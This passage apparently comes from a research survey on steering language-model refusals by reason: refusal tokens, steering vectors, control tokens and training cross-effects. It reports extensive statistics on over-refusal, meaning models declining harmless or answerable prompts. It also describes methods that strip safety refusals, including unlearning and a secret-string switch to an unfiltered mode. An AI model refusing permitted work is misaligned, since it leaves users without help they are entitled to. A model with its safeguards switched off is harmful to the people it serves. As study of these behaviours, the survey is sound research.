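Logistic regression and the human annotators both had trouble separating information hazards from offensive content, and training data limits from other kinds of missing information. Von Recum and colleagues take such shared confusions as a sign that the categories overlap in meaning, though this explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

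Offensive content and information hazards overlap. A reply that warns of psychological harm from racist material contains evidence for both, and annotators wouldn't change their answer if they knew more about the model.

Choosing between training data limits and missing context as the reason for a refusal depends on what was in the model's training data, which the labeller can't see. People and machines both have to guess whether that data included a particular laptop's model number, for example, and they would have to guess even if the two categories had nothing in common.

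Even a better classifier couldn't recover a specific reason from a refusal message that doesn't contain one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, provides an extreme example. The team sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and had a panel of other language models assign one of 16 reasons to each refusal. The list distinguishes concern about pathogens from concern about misuse, but the panel assigned the general code "safety policy" to 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models. The team attributes this to a small number of standard refusal messages.

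People and classifiers also make some of the same mistakes because a reply can help to any degree, and they have to decide where partial refusal ends and compliance begins. The classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* found only 42% of the partial refusals in its test and tended to confuse them with compliance. Human annotators also did badly on that class. Neither of the earlier causes explains these mistakes, since nothing was missing from the replies and the two labels are meant to exclude each other.

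Researchers could separate these explanations by supplying the missing fact and having both people and classifiers label the refusals again. For a model with public training data, they could search the data for the laptop's model number and include the result with each refusal. If the confusion disappears, the text lacked information. If annotators start choosing both labels, the categories overlap. If they still disagree about which label applies, the definitions probably need work.

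### Merging categories

When a classifier keeps confusing two categories, merging them raises its accuracy. It also prevents evaluators from mistaking classification errors for cross-effects. Suppose an evaluator has 100 refusals due to missing context and 100 due to training data limits, and a classifier swaps the labels on 30% of each. A perfectly selective control then removes every missing-context refusal and no others. Refusals fall by 70 points in the set labelled "missing context" and by 30 in the set labelled "training data limits", because 30 of the requests in the second set belong in the first. The control appears to have a large cross-effect, with an entanglement ratio of 30/70, or 0.43, but the classifier's errors caused all of it.

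With the categories merged, the evaluator sees only a 50-point fall in refusals and no leak. But a control that removed half of each kind of refusal would produce the same fall. The chatbot can ask the user for missing context, but asking doesn't help when the user wants an obscure fact that the chatbot never learned. An operator might therefore reasonably want to change how the chatbot handles one kind of refusal and leave the other alone.

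Frequent overlap between two categories is a weaker reason to merge them than difficulty telling them apart. Mo and colleagues reduced 19 categories to 15 by merging those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. By that rule, a service that received many requests for explicit images might merge the "explicit content" category with "modalities". If its operator then added an image generator but wanted to keep the ban on explicit pictures, the operator would have no separate label for refusals made only because the system couldn't produce images, which should stop.

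Developers can also use fine categories for some purposes and coarse ones for others. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety system for images and text, predicts 15 categories of harm but uses 55 narrower ones to collect its images. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses fine subcategories to locate a classifier's failures and to match its categories to a customer's rules, but keeps the training labels binary to limit errors.

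An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can sometimes avoid merging altogether. Let $x$ be the true change in missing-context refusals and $y$ the true change in refusals due to training data limits. In the example above,

$$0.7x + 0.3y = -70, \qquad 0.3x + 0.7y = -30,$$

which gives $x = -100$ and $y = 0$, the correct result. This requires a sample with reliable human labels to estimate the 30%, and it assumes that mislabelled refusals respond to the control like the others of their kind. It also becomes less precise as the error rate rises. At 50%, both labelled sets contain the same mixture, the left-hand sides of the two equations are identical, and the evaluator can no longer recover $x$ and $y$ separately.

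## A separate refusal token for each reason

With the refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues, a model labels its own refusal before writing it, whereas a classifier reads the refusal afterward. Software can override the model's choice of token, so the labels also work as controls.

### How the tokens work

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, and about 1,000 contrast prompts with helpful answers. They added a token to the start of every training reply. Refusals got one of five refusal tokens, depending on their CoCoNot category, and all other replies got a "respond" token. For example, if a user asked for help fixing a program but didn't include the code, the reply began with the token for incomplete requests.

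The model learns from these examples which of the six tokens should open its reply. It also learns, imperfectly, to follow a refusal token with a refusal and the respond token with an answer. In one tally of replies from a model with category tokens, 945 of the 988 that opened with a refusal token were refusals. Many of the exceptions were disclaimers followed by an answer. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, the model wrote the humanizing token, a disclaimer that it had no opinions, and then a summary of the science. The model also refused in 68 (18%) of the 383 replies that opened with the respond token, so forcing that token doesn't guarantee an answer.

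By default, the software samples the opening token, meaning that it draws one at random according to the probabilities. To strengthen refusals for a chosen set of reasons $S$, Jain's team replaced sampling with a category-threshold rule, which needs a threshold $T$ between 0 and 1:

1. Read the probabilities of the five refusal tokens and the respond token.
2. Find the refusal token with the highest probability, and call it $k$.
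3. If $k$ belongs to $S$ and $p_k > T$, write $k$.
4. Otherwise, write whichever of the six tokens has the highest probability.

The probabilities below are invented. The tokens for incomplete and indeterminate requests get no probability. $S$ contains humanizing and indeterminate requests, and $T$ is 0.1.

| Request | Humanizing | Unsupported | Safety | Respond | Likeliest token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
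| What's your favourite season? | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 | Answers | Refuses |
| Summarise the article behind this link | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.60 | Answers | Answers |
| Which airline's shares should I buy? | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Answers | Answers |

The rule does what the operator wants for the first two requests. In the third, the refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.55, but the most likely one is "unsupported", which the operator didn't select. The humanizing token has a probability of 0.20, which is above the threshold, but it has no effect because the rule applies only to the most likely refusal token. A request with several moderate reasons for refusal can therefore get an answer.

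Jain's team also tried a sum threshold, which is a single control for all five reasons. It adds up the five refusal probabilities and refuses if the total exceeds $T$. At $T = 0.5$, it would refuse the question about shares and answer the other two.

A third method adds a constant $B$ to the scores of the selected tokens before the software converts scores into probabilities. If one token has probability $p$, its new probability is

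$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{B}}{1 - p + p\,e^{B}}.$$

The team chose $B = 4$ after trying 1, 2, 4 and 8. This multiplies a token's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises a probability of 2% to 53%.

### Switching off one token at a time

To test whether the categories can be controlled independently, the team suppressed one refusal token at a time, so the model could never write it, and measured refusals in all five categories. The CoCoNot test has 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 contrast prompts. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged which replies were refusals.

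Suppressing a category's refusal token generally reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the others. Jain and colleagues show this in a bar chart without printed values, so the effects are hard to compare precisely. The exception was humanizing requests, which the model kept refusing even when it could not write the humanizing token.

The team read through these requests and found that many resembled requests in other categories. A number of them asked for stock or financial recommendations. A model has several grounds for declining to recommend a stock:

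- It has no personal view.
- It can't see today's prices.
- It can't see what the user already owns.
- Its developer may not want it to give financial advice.

For many humanizing requests, the model had in fact been writing a different category's token all along.

Suppressing the humanizing token can fail in two ways on the stock question. If the model opens its reply with the "unsupported" token, removing the humanizing token changes nothing. If the model prefers the humanizing token, removing it raises the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion, including those for other refusals. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for humanizing, 0.25 for unsupported, 0.15 for safety and 0.15 for respond. Without the humanizing token, the other three rise to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, so the model will probably still refuse. For a purely humanizing request, with 0.90 on humanizing, 0.07 on respond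 and 0.03 on the others, the respond token would rise to 0.70.

On this explanation, the model has more than one sufficient reason to refuse stock advice, and the humanizing control may work properly even though it appears not to. The labels could also be at fault, because CoCoNot assigns each request to only one category. A model that opens its reply to a stock question with the "unsupported" token is wrong only according to CoCoNot's label.

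Another possible explanation is the UltraChat data. A model trained on UltraChat alone, with no CoCoNot refusals, declined 69% of humanizing requests, compared with between 38% and 55% in the other four categories. UltraChat therefore probably contains many replies in which a chatbot says it has no opinions. If the later training put the respond token before those replies, the model would have learned to disclaim opinions after that token too, and no refusal token would control that behavior.

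Suppressing several tokens together could distinguish between these explanations. If the model answers stock questions with the humanizing, unsupported and safety tokens all suppressed, the reasons overlapped. If it still declines after the respond token, the habit of declining comes from another part of its training.

### Lowering the threshold for two reasons

The team then tried to increase refusals for humanizing and indeterminate requests, which had two of the lowest refusal rates, by setting $T = 0.1$ for both at once. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. The last two rows are for a second model, trained with a single refusal token shared by all the reasons.

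| Setting | Humanizing | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Safety | Unsupported | Contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, sampled | 85.2 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 |
| Threshold of 0.1 for two categories | 90.1 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 11.9 |
| Bias of 4 for two categories | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 11.8 |
| Single token, sampled | 87.8 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 13.3 |
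| Single token, threshold of 0.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 22.8 |

With the category threshold, humanizing refusals rose by 4.9 percentage points and indeterminate refusals by 8.0. Wrongful refusals of contrast prompts rose by 0.3 points, or about one prompt out of 379. But refusals of unsupported requests, which were not targeted, rose by 3.8 points, nearly as much as humanizing refusals.

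Some of that rise could be a real cross-effect, because the lower threshold applies to an unsupported request when its strongest refusal token is "humanizing" or "indeterminate". Some may also come from the comparison itself, because the baseline samples its tokens whereas the rule falls back on the most likely one. If the "unsupported" token has a probability of 0.7, a model that samples refuses in about seven runs out of ten, while a model that always takes the most likely token refuses every time. Refusal is the more likely outcome for most of the test requests, so dropping the sampling would raise refusal rates in every category even without a threshold. A run that used only step 4 of the rule would show how much of the 3.8 points this accounts for.

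Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The five categories average 200 requests each. With refusal rates near 87%, the uncertainty on a difference between two independent samples of that size is about 7 points. The uncertainty here is smaller because both settings were tested on the same requests, but a shift of 1.3 points, like the one for incomplete requests, is little evidence of a real effect.

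In the single-token model, lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised refusals in every category. The rate of wrongly refused contrast prompts rose from 13.3% to 22.8%, an increase of about 70%. Jain and colleagues say this rate doubled, which is true if 22.8% is compared with the category-token model's 11.6%. The single-token model still refused about 36 more harmless prompts after the change, compared with one more with the category threshold.

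The entanglement ratio allows a rough comparison of the three methods. With humanizing and indeterminate refusals as the intended targets, and the size of the shifts averaged within the targeted and untargeted categories, the ratio is 0.29 for the category threshold, 0.24 for the bias and 0.71 for the single token. The category tokens give more selective control than the single token, although they also shift unsupported refusals, which were not a target.

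The comparison on contrast prompts is not entirely fair, because the single-token threshold applied to every kind of request, while the category threshold applied only to humanizing and indeterminate requests. If few of the contrast prompts resemble those two kinds, the category threshold had little chance to cause wrong refusals. Lowering the threshold for all five category tokens would have made the comparison fairer.

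The team also reports that the category threshold raised the $F_1$ score for deciding whether to refuse, from 0.935 to 0.946. The sum threshold also reached 0.946 at its best setting, 0.6. Since the sum threshold ignores the reason for refusing, a higher $F_1$ is not evidence that the reasons can be separated.

### Filled and empty cells

The experiment suppressed five refusal tokens one at a time and measured the effect of each on all five categories and on contrast prompts. It covers all 25 combinations of token and category, but only for suppression. The results for these combinations are available only as bars in a chart. Four of the five tokens clearly affected their own category. The humanizing token showed no clear effect on its own, so its small effects on other categories aren't evidence of independence.

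Only the threshold experiment tested strengthening the controls to increase refusals. It strengthened the humanizing and indeterminate controls together, so the rise in unsupported refusals can't be attributed to either one. No experiment strengthened either of those controls alone, or strengthened the controls for incomplete, safety or unsupported refusals. Testing this for safety refusals would require harder requests, since the model already refused 99.2% of the safety requests it was tested on. The experiments also don't show whether the controls stay independent at other settings.

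The two experiments suggest that humanizing refusals are easier to increase than to reduce. One would expect this if any one of several reasons is enough for a refusal. Lowering the threshold for one reason adds refusals, but if one reason is removed, the model can still refuse for the others.

### One model and one taxonomy

Jain's team also reports benefits from refusal tokens in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but the category experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model that is several generations old. It is an open question whether a stronger model would sort stock questions more neatly or identify even more reasons to decline them.

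The training labels and the test categories both came from CoCoNot's taxonomy. This makes independence easier to achieve, because the model was trained to tell those categories apart. An operator might have a privacy rule that covers some safety requests and some unsupported ones. The operator can't assume that the tokens would match that rule, and would have to label new examples and train the model again.

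The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, is another weak point. The team checked its verdicts by hand and found them good enough, but it comes from the same family as the model it judged. Replies like the one about climate change are also hard to classify, and they are concentrated among humanizing requests, the category that behaved oddly. A stricter or looser rule for disclaimers would change the results for that category.

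### Directions in a model trained with the tokens

*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined how the category tokens had changed the model's activations. The project's code, in RishabSA's repository of the same name, loads a version of Llama 3 8B that had already learned the category tokens from refusal and contrast data. The team found that this fine-tuning had produced separable directions in the activations, each aligned with one category of refusal.

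They turned these directions into steering vectors and used them in two ways. In the first, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) classifies the prompt as harmful or benign. The software then uses the vector for the relevant category to steer the model towards refusal or away from it. In the second, they trained a mixture of all the category vectors that acts as one intervention. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they first rescaled the activations to keep the directions with the most variation from dominating. The mixture also worked on other models with the same architecture, without further training.

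Both methods refused more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones than the baselines did. On CoCoNot, Alagharu and colleagues report that the steered model refused 96.1% of the requests it should refuse and 1.58% of the contrast prompts. With sampling, Jain's team measured a refusal rate of 11.6% on the contrast prompts. Part of that difference may come from Alagharu's team using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

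These totals combine all the categories, so they don't show how each vector affects each category. The probe also decides which way to steer, so a single refusal vector with a good probe might achieve much the same result. A test of separate control would apply the vector for safety requests to incomplete requests and measure what changes.

Joad and colleagues had also found distinct directions in ordinary models, and steering along any of them had similar effects. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removed parts of the activations instead of adding to them. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model without refusal tokens, and compared its refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its own instructions. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrote the activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.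 The researchers then switched off the 250 features most closely tied to one kind of refusal.

At layer 20 of 42, the changes in refusal rates were as follows, with harmful requests in the top row, questions about instructions in the bottom row, and the features for each kind of refusal in the same order from left to right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -45 & -5 \\ 0 & -65 \end{pmatrix}$$

This looks like nearly independent control in a model that nobody had trained to label its reasons, though each row rests on only 10 to 20 prompts and the refusal rates come from phrase matching. A language model also judged the replies, and by its labels, the replies to questions about instructions mostly changed from open refusals to evasions. Only two of the 20 were neither, up from none. At layer 31, switching off the features for harmful requests made the model more compliant with both kinds of request, by 0.75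 and 0.65 points on a five-point scale. So whether a control is selective can depend on the layer where an engineer applies it.

### Several controls at once

Jain's model writes only one refusal token per reply, which works poorly when there are several reasons to decline a request. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the tokens before the user's request, where an operator can combine as many as needed. Each control consists of a few artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers with no meaning in ordinary text. Training adjusts only those numbers, not the model's weights. With five tokens per category, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 20,500 numbers for each category.

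The categories are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, topics that a company might want to block for children. The team collected 500 requests for each and checked that ordinary models answer them by default. During training, they switched on different combinations of control tokens, and the model learned to refuse requests in the active categories. For all other requests, the team penalised any difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the control tokens, to limit the tokens' effect on those requests.

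The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one control active and with four. "Targeted" is the percentage of requests refused in active categories, and "other" is the percentage refused by mistake.

| Method | One active: targeted | One active: other | Four active: targeted | Four active: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7 | 10.2 | 44.5 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.4 | 7.3 | 98.9 | 6.1 |
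| Control tokens, five per category | 99.8 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

With one control active, the entanglement ratio is about 0.04, far lower than in Jain's threshold experiment. Peng and colleagues attribute the further fall in mistaken refusals, from 4.3% to 1.8%, to the richer combinations in training. Also, with four of the five categories active, only one remains that the model could refuse by mistake.

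The low ratio is partly due to the choice of categories. Alcohol and horror are easy to tell apart, the team filtered out ambiguous requests, and all five are should-not categories. A request for a drinking game with betting would belong to two of them, and these averages don't show how the controls handle such cases or which pairs of categories interfere. If the alcohol control caused 16% of betting requests to fail but didn't affect the other three categories, its average over the four would be only 4%.

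*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that can give a request more than one label. PACT writes out a risk label, then looks up the action the operator has chosen for it: comply, redirect the user to something constructive, or reject. If the labels' actions conflict, fixed priority rules decide which one applies. Suppose a request counts as both gambling and financial advice, the operator allows gambling but rejects financial advice, and rejection takes priority. The model will still refuse, but the operator can see that the financial advice label caused the refusal. PACT also first checks for a fixed list of severe risks, which no operator can set to "comply".

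A separate refusal token for each reason gives finer control than the method in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), where a secret string in the system prompt switches the model between constructive, unfiltered and refusing modes for all topics at once.

### Instructions in place of tokens

Operators who can't retrain a model usually write instructions, which also have cross-effects. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models that accept images a set of harmless questions that the images couldn't answer. They then added one of three instructions before or after the question. The first was to refuse if the image lacked the evidence. The second was to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally. The third, which didn't specify a reason for refusing, was to refuse anything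 that should not be answered.

| Model | Evidence instruction | Safety instruction | General instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | +27.0 / +19.4 | +13.2 / +10.3 | +41.4 / +33.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | +38.9 / +30.8 | +6.3 / +0.2 | +30.9 / +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +30.3 / +45.2 | −1.6 / −2.3 | +21.6 / +27.3 |

Each cell gives the change in refusals, in percentage points, when the instruction comes before the question and when it comes after. The safety instruction should have had no effect, since none of the questions was harmful. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it had no detectable effect. In the smallest model it caused about half as many extra refusals as the evidence instruction, even though it included an explicit direction to answer harmless questions. In InternVL3-8B, moving the safety instruction from before the question to after it nearly eliminated the extra refusals it caused.

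These results fill only the missing-evidence row of a matrix. Suresh and colleagues used no harmful requests in this test, so the near-zero effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B may only mean that the model responds weakly to the safety instruction.

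## How training on one kind of refusal changes the others

Refusal tokens and written instructions let an operator adjust a model's refusals after training. Developers can also change them through training, but adding examples of one kind of refusal may increase the other kinds too. Jain and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B to decline only questions about events more recent than its training data.

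### Refusing questions about recent events

The team used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to write a question about each of a set of newspaper articles, based on the article's opening. For recent articles, the model also wrote a short refusal explaining that the answer required current information. The team mixed up to 2,000 of these refusals into Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with almost no refusals. They tested the trained model on new questions about recent events, on the rest of CoCoNot, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

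Training a model to guess less about recent news also raised its refusals of trivia questions from about 0% to about 15%, and its refusals in the rest of CoCoNot from about 40% to about 50%. As few as 200 refusals in the training data raised both rates. The trivia increase is over-refusal. The CoCoNot increase is also a side effect, but not a harmful one, because a model should decline those requests.

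Putting a refusal token before each refusal limited the spread when there were few refusals, but helped less as their number grew. Adding one contrast prompt for every refusal prevented the spread. These prompts were questions about articles from 1990 to 2020, paired with answers.

### Why contrast prompts limit the spread

A model can learn any rule that predicts the replies in its training data. "Refuse questions about events after the cut-off" predicts the refusals perfectly, but so does "refuse questions about the news" if the data contains few answered questions about the news. Suppose Alpaca contains 100 questions about the news, all answered. The table shows how often each rule would be right when it predicts a refusal.

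| Training data | "Refuse news questions" | "Refuse questions about later events" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 refusals | 95% | 100% |
| 2,000 refusals and 200 contrast prompts | 87% | 100% |
| 2,000 refusals and 2,000 contrast prompts | 49% | 100% |

With equal numbers of refusals and contrast prompts, the broad rule is wrong about half the time, so training pushes the model towards the narrow one. With one contrast prompt for every ten refusals, roughly the ratio in CoCoNot's training data, the broad rule still works fairly well. When Jain's team trained on CoCoNot's refusals alone, without tokens, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of the test's contrast prompts. Adding the contrast data reduced this to 18.2%, still far above the 1.3% for a model trained on UltraChat alone.

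The temporal experiment may have taught an even narrower rule than the team intended. Their instructions encouraged phrases such as "this year" and "next month" in the questions to be refused, and banned them from the contrast prompts, which had to give exact dates. A model could succeed by refusing any question that contained such a phrase. It might then decline to suggest exercises for "this week" but guess who won a tennis final in July 2025. The test questions came from the same process, so they would not reveal this mistake.

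The team told the larger model to write the contrast answers from memory, and to make something up if necessary without admitting it, so that it wouldn't reproduce the articles. The contrast data may therefore have taught some confident guessing as well as when to refuse. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two, because a wrong answer to a trivia question counts as an answer.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied the same problem in safety training. They had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 with weak safeguards refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on general data and the original harmful requests paired with refusals, it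 refused 71%. It refused only 45% of much looser paraphrases, so refusals spread less to requests that were less similar to the training data.

The choice of harmless data mattered more than the amount. A model trained with about 22,000 Alpaca examples refused 96% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. A model trained with only 248 of the harmless rewrites instead refused 1%, but it complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% for the Alpaca model. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded differently.

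Whether the model refused maths problems also depended on the training method. When the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards acceptable replies instead of supplying them, the model refused no maths problems with either dataset. But with Alpaca, it still refused 98% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 57% with the rewrites.

### Apologies and reasons

The replies in the training data also affect how far refusal spreads. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety replies into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied which parts of the safety replies they included.

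Training on rationales without stock refusal statements reduces false refusals but makes models slightly less safe on some tests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest after training on statements and rationales together, and with 71% after training on rationales alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Rationales that named the requested action raised compliance with safe prompts further, to 80%. Dropping the statements also raised Mistral's compliance with safe prompts, from 49% to 75%.

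Models refuse safe prompts partly because the same opening is repeated. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, compliance with safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one, compliance was 55%. A fixed opening apparently lets superficial features of the request determine the type of reply from the first word.

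To test this, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a particular word. They counted false refusals, including partial ones, on 50 harmless queries for each of five words. The table gives the changes from the rationale-only model in percentage points, so one query equals 2 points.

| Harmless queries with | "Drug" refused | "Kill" refused | "Money" refused | "Steal" refused | "Shoot" refused |
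|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | +10 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| "kill" | −4 | +6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| "money" | +18 | +18 | +24 | +18 | +18 |
| "steal" | −6 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| "shoot" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +16 |

Apart from the "money" row, this is close to the cross-effect matrix that independent controls would produce, although the columns are words and not reasons. Refusals of the money queries increased whichever word the statement was paired with. Many of these queries may have been borderline, so that a small general increase in caution was enough to cause refusals. The rationale-only model may also have refused unusually few of them by chance.

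However, models respond more to harm than to wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately, with 120 prompts for each combination. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt, even without the alarming words, and 59% of the harmless prompts that contained them. In a further test where the refusal rate for harmful prompts started below 100%, removing the words lowered it by only 7 percentage points. The words seem to add to the evidence of harm without replacing it.

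### Changing refusals in one domain of harm

In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, such as targeted propaganda, while still answering factual questions about politics. In one version, refusals of the manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe replies on three tests of other harms fell from 26% to 0.1%. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%, so the model had not simply become better at recognising harm.

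In a separate comparison, the team added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the political requests, with answers, to the training data. Refusals of new, borderline harmless prompts fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 92% to 88%. Operators can therefore reduce refusals of harmless requests within a topic and keep most refusals of harmful ones, at least for this topic and model.

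Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite change in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They reduced refusals in one domain and measured refusal rates in seven. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. "Safety" is a broad category drawn from several tests of harmful requests. In the last column, the training data also included refusals from the other domains.

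| Domain measured | Original | Cybersecurity reduced | Safety reduced | Safety reduced, others reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 70 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 41 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 57 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 33 |

Reducing safety refusals lowered cybersecurity refusals by about the same amount (an entanglement ratio of about 1), while reducing cybersecurity refusals lowered safety refusals about half as much (a ratio of 0.49). In Qwen2.5 7B, the cybersecurity change had less effect on safety refusals, which fell from 98% to 91%, but the safety change again had wide effects on other refusals.

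Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the domains' activations in an early layer of the original Mistral. Cybersecurity was most similar to safety, and safety was similar to all the other domains, which roughly matches where the changes spread. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the similarity could also arise because a category as broad as "safety" probably contains requests resembling those in every other domain.

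Adding refusals from other domains fully restored cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored bias refusals. The same addition worked much better in Mistral under a second training method. Bias refusals ended at 96% and cybersecurity refusals at 99%, while safety refusals stayed at 28%. The incomplete recovery in the table was therefore not a fixed limit of the model, though the second method did not fully restore bias or cybersecurity refusals in Qwen.

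### Training for ignorance and for safety

Few studies train a model on two quite different reasons for declining and vary the order. Son and colleagues did so while preparing models for their internal comparison. One stage taught models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and the other taught them to refuse unsafe requests, using data designed to reduce over-refusal. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

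| Training | MMLU correct | Trivia correct | Trivia refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9 | 63.1 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 48.5 | 32.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Both mixed together | 55.4 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 16.0 |

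Knowledge training followed by safety training kept most of the model's general ability and its correct trivia answers, while the reverse order suppressed both. Reversing the order also greatly reduced correct trivia answers in Gemma, from 67.5% to 43.6%, but only slightly in Qwen, from 44.8% to 41.1%.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can broadly suppress answers when knowledge training follows it. Their results for Llama suggest that the knowledge stage is at least as responsible. Knowledge training alone more than doubled refusals of safe prompts, while safety training alone roughly halved them. The last stage seems to have had more influence, and only the safety stage included anything to reduce refusals of safe prompts.

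Order explains only part of the result. Mixing the two datasets kept refusals of safe prompts low but produced even fewer correct trivia answers than the bad order. Safety training alone also nearly doubled trivia refusals. Its protection against over-refusal applied to harmless requests that look dangerous, not to ordinary trivia questions.

### A shared mechanism or an unmarked boundary?

When training on one kind of refusal increases another, that alone doesn't show that the two reasons share a mechanism. If a developer's only training examples about the news are questions the model should refuse, the data doesn't indicate where refusals should stop. In the same model, refusals can spread widely or hardly at all, depending on the harmless examples in the training data. The second Mistral result shows that refusals in several domains can stay high while those in another fall. *Abstain-R1*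 (2026) describes a small model that learned to abstain more often on unanswerable questions while becoming more accurate on answerable ones.

Given these results, much of the spread is better explained by training that didn't teach the model when to refuse than by a shared mechanism. They don't rule out a shared mechanism, because a model could have a general tendency to refuse and still learn when to apply it. In the studies by López-Ávila and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, contrast data that taught a model to answer harmless requests also made it slightly more willing to answer harmful ones, which may indicate some coupling. But the researchers had deliberately made the two kinds of request similar, so some of this effect would be likely even without a tendency common to all refusals. The spread between ignorance refusals and safety refusals in Llama is harder to attribute to similar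 requests, but Son and colleagues did not test whether separate training objectives would prevent it.

The contrast prompts in the temporal experiment marked a boundary only between older and newer events, yet they also stopped refusals from spreading to the rest of CoCoNot, which includes requests for opinions and requests with missing details. The model may have learned a rule about dates that didn't apply to those requests. Or the 2,000 answers may have cancelled the effect of the 2,000 refusals on a general tendency to refuse. Training a model on the contrast prompts without the refusals would help to decide between these explanations. If refusals in the rest of CoCoNot fell well below their original 40%, the answers would be reducing a general tendency to refuse and not just marking a boundary.

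## Not knowing and not being allowed, compared inside the model

Training experiments show that refusals for ignorance and for safety can affect each other, but not whether they have a common source in the model. Son and colleagues looked for one in the activations, using their 213 sets of matched prompts. Each set contains a question that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, a request that it should decline for safety, and an answerable control for each. In the example that the team gave to the language model that wrote the controls, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

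| | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building |
| Should answer | The Library of Congress | The building's management office |

Within each matched set, the topic, the task and most of the words stay the same. This keeps differences in topic and phrasing from affecting the refusal directions being compared. The sets cover 20 topics, including forged documents, account break-ins and medical decisions.

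The example also shows two limits of the design. Zane Carter has no phone number, so the question has what von Recum and colleagues call an invalid premise. Most of the other knowledge prompts also concern invented or unverifiable things, not real facts the model doesn't know, such as the price of a loaf of bread in 1911.

The other limit is that both columns compare a named person with an institution. The team's instructions encouraged public institutions as replacements on both sides, so this contrast probably recurs in other sets. The shared contrast would make the two refusal directions more alike even if the model handled the two reasons separately. A control about Sarah Johnson, the user's dentist, would keep the person and remove the privacy problem.

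The team tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both as released and after training on ignorance and then safety. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply.

### The angle between the two directions

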